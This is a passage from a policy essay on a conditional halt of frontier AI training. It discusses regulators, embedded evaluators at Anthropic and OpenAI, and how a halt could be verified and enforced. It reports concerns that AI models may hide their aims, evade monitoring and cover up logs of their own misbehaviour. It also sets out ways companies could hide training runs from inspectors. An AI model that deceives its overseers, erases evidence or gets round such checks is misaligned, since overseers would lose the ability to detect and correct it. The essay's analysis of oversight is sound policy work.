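Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a limit with this effect could raise the risk it was meant to reduce. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan also points out that companies could use the time to find better training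 methods.

Larsen and colleagues worry about training methods too. If companies kept improving them without using them in large runs, capabilities could jump when the limit was lifted, or sooner if someone stole the discoveries. Larsen and colleagues would restrict this research as well. They still favour a perplexity limit with a reasonable outside judge, since it would gain some time and could be the start of a broader standard.

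Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it seems. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan would track perplexity alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A rule could require a review when any one of these measures reached its limit. Companies could then no longer get around the rule by using more reinforcement learning, but the review would still need a standard for deciding whether the model's safeguards were sufficient.

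### The White House and Congress

The heads of several AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman says the laboratories agreed to set standards and best practices for making their systems safer, and he thinks discussing perplexity could help. Amodei says the Accord also encourages the industry to use embedded evaluators. Neither says it requires anyone to stop, though the companies could agree to include such a duty in the standards.

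US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. To release a system, a company would have to take part in the tests and supply information, but the system would not have to pass. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

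Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that are intended to restrain China. None of them would stop an American training run. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh writes that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

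### Regulatory capture and the choice of a judge

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase refers to companies shaping regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this accusation.

The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is in the lead, but a company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule. It is more useful to ask whom each part of the plan would burden, and the waiting period would mostly burden the leader. In Lotz's account, Anthropic's version applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", so a rival catching up would not have to wait.

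Capability thresholds could have the opposite effect. If Anthropic were already selling a model above the threshold, a newcomer might have to make an expensive safety case before selling an equally capable one. Applying the same standard to existing models would remove most of Anthropic's advantage. Karpf does not trust Amodei to set the pace, but he thinks that letting a few companies race without restraint would probably lead to the worst outcomes. His position supports having people outside the industry write the rules.

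A related objection is that proof costs too much for small firms. If a safety case cost $10 million, it would take 2 percent of revenue at a company at California's $500 million threshold, but all the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales. Exempting companies with low revenue protects most start-ups, but also exempts a well-funded laboratory that builds a dangerous model before it has sold anything. A threshold based on the model's capability would cover that laboratory and still exempt most small firms, because they do not train frontier models.

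Officials may also lack the expertise to judge a safety case. Amodei would let the government license outside testers, and the Commission can already appoint independent experts. Leaving the decision to the company because it knows the most would repeat the mistake American regulators made with the 737 MAX.

Expertise helps only up to a point, though, because even specialists cannot yet tell whether a much more capable model is hiding its aims. Under a conditional halt, a judge who cannot follow the evidence has to refuse permission. Legislators who choose such a halt therefore need to pay for good judges if they want to avoid needless delays.

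### Agreements between countries

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Andy Burnham's government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", a set of broad international principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal does not require developers to stop work until they pass an independent check, although such a check could become a condition for going ahead. Burnham has indicated that he wants these principles before a British AI bill, so Britain is unlikely to test a stricter rule at home first.

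*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Countries would agree on a threshold of training computation above which development requires rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

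The treaty would cover development as well as release, and people outside the companies would judge the risks. But a power to pause when risks are unacceptable doesn't specify what happens when an audit is inconclusive. To be a conditional halt, the treaty would have to require developers above the threshold to get the institutes' permission to continue, and require the institutes to withhold it until the audits showed that the risk was low enough.

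A computation threshold would also need regular revision. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models every year. The treaty can adapt to new research, and its members could add perplexity or tests of finished models as further triggers.

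It would be harder to persuade governments to hand over the power to stop their own companies. The UK institute, for example, cannot currently order a halt. If each national institute judged only its own country's developers, governments might suspect one another of leniency. But the United States and China are unlikely to let a foreign institute stop their leading companies. A workable compromise might require each country to enforce the halt itself and show the evidence to the other countries' institutes. The United States and China have so far agreed on a much smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

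## Checking compliance and enforcing a halt

To decide whether a halt is justified, a regulator has to check whether the developer's safety argument is sound and whether the facts in it are true. After ordering a halt, it has to check whether the developer has stopped the activity. Each of these three checks needs different access.

An inspector can judge whether an argument is sound only with the full safety case, the raw test results and the expertise to notice what is missing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research in May 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. By reading the argument closely, METR could find faults in the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions.

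To check the facts, inspectors need original logs, training data, saved versions of the model from different stages of training, and staff who can speak freely. For a 2025 review, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all supplied by Anthropic. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewer could have chosen what to show. An inspector who can search the company's systems depends less on its honesty, but the records may still be wrong. In an October 2026 post listed in its *Updates*, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

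To confirm that training has stopped, an inspector needs a list of the company's chips, a record of what those chips are running, and the right to enter data centres, including undeclared ones. The inspector does not need a view on misalignment. An evaluator based at the company's headquarters might answer the other two questions well but never learn about a cluster rented abroad in another firm's name.

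### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access on the grounds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

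Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and six METR employees had started work by mid-October. They have company equipment and workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls within them.

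METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

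The access was still useful. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, and one test for such models includes a doubling in the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Under a conditional halt, somebody would have to decide between the company's reading and the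 evaluator's.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Team and host | Length | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Redactions in agreed categories, applied by Anthropic |
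| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions of confidential information; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results about models used only internally |
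| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because a model can do harm before its release. However, it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can block releases.

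Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessor teams seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee with bad news good reason to stay quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

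Apollo Research also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but the regulator needs to know the same day if assessors find that a training run should stop.

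### How independent the evaluators are

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

METR has attracted stronger criticism from Gyges (2026), who concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. It had about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, but it does accept free use of the companies' models, which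 Gyges argues is worth a great deal of money. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Gyges traces some of its earlier funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic.

Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement amounts to sabotage of real oversight. METR has publicly rejected one of Anthropic's safety arguments and disputed part of another, which a captured evaluator would probably have avoided. In March 2026 its staff found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October they and a colleague from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore have good reason to take METR's findings seriously.

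The objection about authority is much harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent the government, and a bank cannot remove them. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report may soften the report without meaning to, and one that does not soften it may not be invited back. Legal authority does not guarantee effective oversight either. The US Federal Reserve's supervisors found problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but, as the Fed's own review concluded, did not act forcefully enough.

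Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in the developer they assess. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding. If all frontier developers paid a levy and a public body distributed the money, no company would choose and supply its own inspector. The evaluators would also need a legal right to stay, and someone with the power to order a halt would have to read their reports.

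### Checking from outside that training has stopped

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply, would occupy about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site of that size.

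The next step is to find out who owns the chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so a government could require manufacturers to report every sale and owners to report every transfer. In 2025, METR suggested that the US government also prepare to require reports of training runs above a certain scale. Inspectors could compare those reports with the chip records and visit the data centres to count the chips.

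The amount of power a data centre uses shows whether its chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or serving customers, which a company may still be doing during a training halt. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explained in 2025 that large training runs make power use swing sharply, because thousands of chips switch together between calculating and exchanging results. An inspector could look for these swings. But the engineers were describing ways to smooth them out, because they can damage the electricity grid, and a company could use the same methods to try to hide a training run.

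Inspectors can learn more from the chips themselves. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and that a developer later account for a sample of the snapshots. Inspectors would need to check only some of the chips. If a company secretly used 1 percent of a large data centre's chips for training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The method works only for chips that inspectors know about and whose records nobody has altered.

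In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere describe six largely separate ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that defeated one check would still face the others. Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

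A company planning a secret run also has to trust everyone who knows about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. Automated research therefore weakens whistleblowing, one of the best ways to catch cheating. Legal protection for whistleblowers is also incomplete. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, which may not include an engineer who notices an unexplained computing cluster.

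### What these methods miss

A developer can try to avoid inspection by using a cluster smaller than those inspectors look for. A training run of 10^24 operations needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days, and these would fit in one large room. For this reason, a draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, would have governments register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. The low threshold would close most of the loophole, but it would also subject many universities and ordinary businesses to inspection.

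Reinforcement learning on an existing model is harder to spot than pre-training. Most of the work is the model attempting tasks, which can look much like serving customers, and the chips do not all have to be in one place. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights on computers scattered around the world. If inspectors could check a halt only by looking for giant pre-training runs, it would barely slow this kind of progress.

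One option is to approve a fixed set of models and check that the company runs nothing else. Inspectors would keep a protected copy of each approved model, record a sample of the data centre's traffic, and rerun it on the copies to see whether the outputs match. Adam Karvonen and colleagues showed in 2025 that this comparison can reveal within about 300 tokens that an operator has substituted a compressed version of a model. It should also detect further training that changes the model's answers enough, but inspectors would see only the traffic that passes through the monitoring equipment.

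Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, needs far less computing power than building the stronger model did. DeepSeek improved several smaller open models by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with R1, the model it released in January 2025. A halted company's customers could do something similar without its knowledge. The company can look for accounts that collect outputs on a large scale, but a patient customer can spread the requests over many accounts.

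Open-weight models also make a halt harder to enforce, because nobody can recall them and anyone with enough chips can continue training them. A secret project could therefore start from the best open model available when the halt begins.

A developer could also move its work abroad. A government can apply its rule to everything its companies do worldwide, including on computers they rent from others, and make chip exports conditional on inspection. Response times can also help to show where a chip is. If a chip answers a coded message from a known server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, because a signal in optical fibre cannot make a longer round trip in that time. Nvidia developed location software based on such delays in 2025, though customers could choose whether to install it.

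Without such checks, determined buyers can obtain large numbers of chips through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H100 and in one cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

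### What cheating would cost

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion secretly keeps training through a three-month halt. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for this company. If the company has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $750 million.

Now suppose that the secret work raises the next year's revenue by 10 percent, or $5 billion, and that half of this is profit. The company gains $2.5 billion, so its average net gain after fines is $1.75 billion. Better detection alone would not deter it, because it would still gain $1 billion if regulators caught it every time. Cheating is profitable on average when the gain is greater than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. To deter this company when it has a 50 percent chance of being caught, a fine would have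 to exceed $5 billion, or 10 percent of turnover.

Investors may value a lead far more highly than this. A 1 percent rise in the share price of a $1 trillion company adds $10 billion to its value. If the company had a 50 percent chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to outweigh that gain.

Another penalty is to make the company delete the model, so that it gains from the secret work only if nobody discovers it. The US Federal Trade Commission did this on a small scale in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. A regulator could also cut off the company's access to chips for a time. If the company made no profit for one quarter as a result, it would lose a further $6.25 billion.

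| Penalty if caught | Average result of cheating, at even odds |
|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | Gain of $1.75 billion |
| Fine of 10% of turnover | Break-even |
| Deletion of the model and a 3% fine | Gain of $0.5 billion |
| Deletion, a 3% fine and no chips for three months | Loss of about $2.6 billion |

These results leave out the cost of the secret run, and deleting a model does not erase what its developers learned. The numbers are invented, but losing access to chips hurts a frontier developer in a way that a fine of a few percent does not. A government might hesitate to take the chips, though, because hospitals, businesses and the government itself may rely on the company's services. A company that knows this may doubt the threat. A regulator could make the threat more believable by threatening to take only the chips used for research.

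The deterrent effect of an order to stop for longer is simpler to work out. If a company gains three months by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, it breaks even when the order delays it by six months. The order has to last more than six months to deter it, and inspectors then have to check that a company that broke the first halt obeys the second.

Personal liability targets the people who make the decisions. Under American law, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar law could require executives to certify that a halt is in force. Executives could not pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, and an employee asked to help with a secret training run would have a good reason to refuse. Whistleblowers could also receive a share of the fine. America's financial regulator pays them 10 to 30 percent in large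 cases, which would be at least $150 million for a $1.5 billion fine. That might raise the chance of detection more than another team of inspectors would.

Penalties don't deter executives who sincerely believe that their next model is safe and will make the company rich, and after a global catastrophe there may be no court left to impose them. To prevent the worst harms, inspectors have to detect a forbidden training run early enough to stop it.

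### The United States and China

The United States and China have agreed on very little that would help with a halt. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for AI incidents. If an escaped AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, the hotline could help prevent a military response. But it doesn't give either government the right to inspect anything, and neither agreement limits training.

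Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. These aims partly conflict. The controls make chips scarcer and therefore easier to count, but they also encourage China to make its own and smugglers to hide theirs. Inspectors would have to track Chinese-made chips too, and China would have little reason to allow this without something in return, such as access to American chips that are subject to inspection.

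Each government would also worry that the other's inspectors were spies. An inspection that revealed model weights or training methods could give a rival the advance that the halt was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on methods that keep this information confidential. For example, experts from both countries could jointly build a monitoring device that reports only whether the work in a data centre follows the rules. Both sides would have to be sure that the device had no hidden functions, which would take years of joint engineering.

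*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on tools of this kind. Governments can build them without first agreeing whether a halt is necessary. If they wait for an emergency, they will have to rely on crude methods, such as switching off whole data centres. That is easy to verify but would also cut off services that nobody considers dangerous.

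If a government breaks the agreement, no court can fine it, but the other side can withhold chips, impose sanctions or resume its own training. The threat to resume training gives both sides a reason to comply if each fears a race, but a false accusation could end the agreement as quickly as a true one.

Critics of an international rule can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. The ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer has a better record. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising years after its production should have ended. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. That violation left measurable evidence in the air, but a secret training run might leave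 none. A single illegal AI system might also do far more damage than a modest amount of illegal CFC-11.

Even so, a rule can reduce the risk without catching everyone. Suppose five developers would each build a system with an independent 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 18 percent. If a rule stops four of them and the fifth continues in secret, which doubles its risk, the total falls to 8 percent. The rule would make matters worse only if secrecy raised the fifth developer's risk above 18 percent, or if that developer gained enough power to threaten everyone else. The developers that stopped would still have their existing models for defence.

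Enforcement can also slow cheating that it fails to detect. A country that could hide only 5 percent of the computing power needed to finish a training run in 100 days would take about five and a half years to complete the same run. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, it would take about 21 months. Imperfect enforcement could therefore support a halt of about a year much better than a ten-year halt. A longer halt would also need limits on research into more efficient training, which inspectors would find far harder to monitor than the number of chips.
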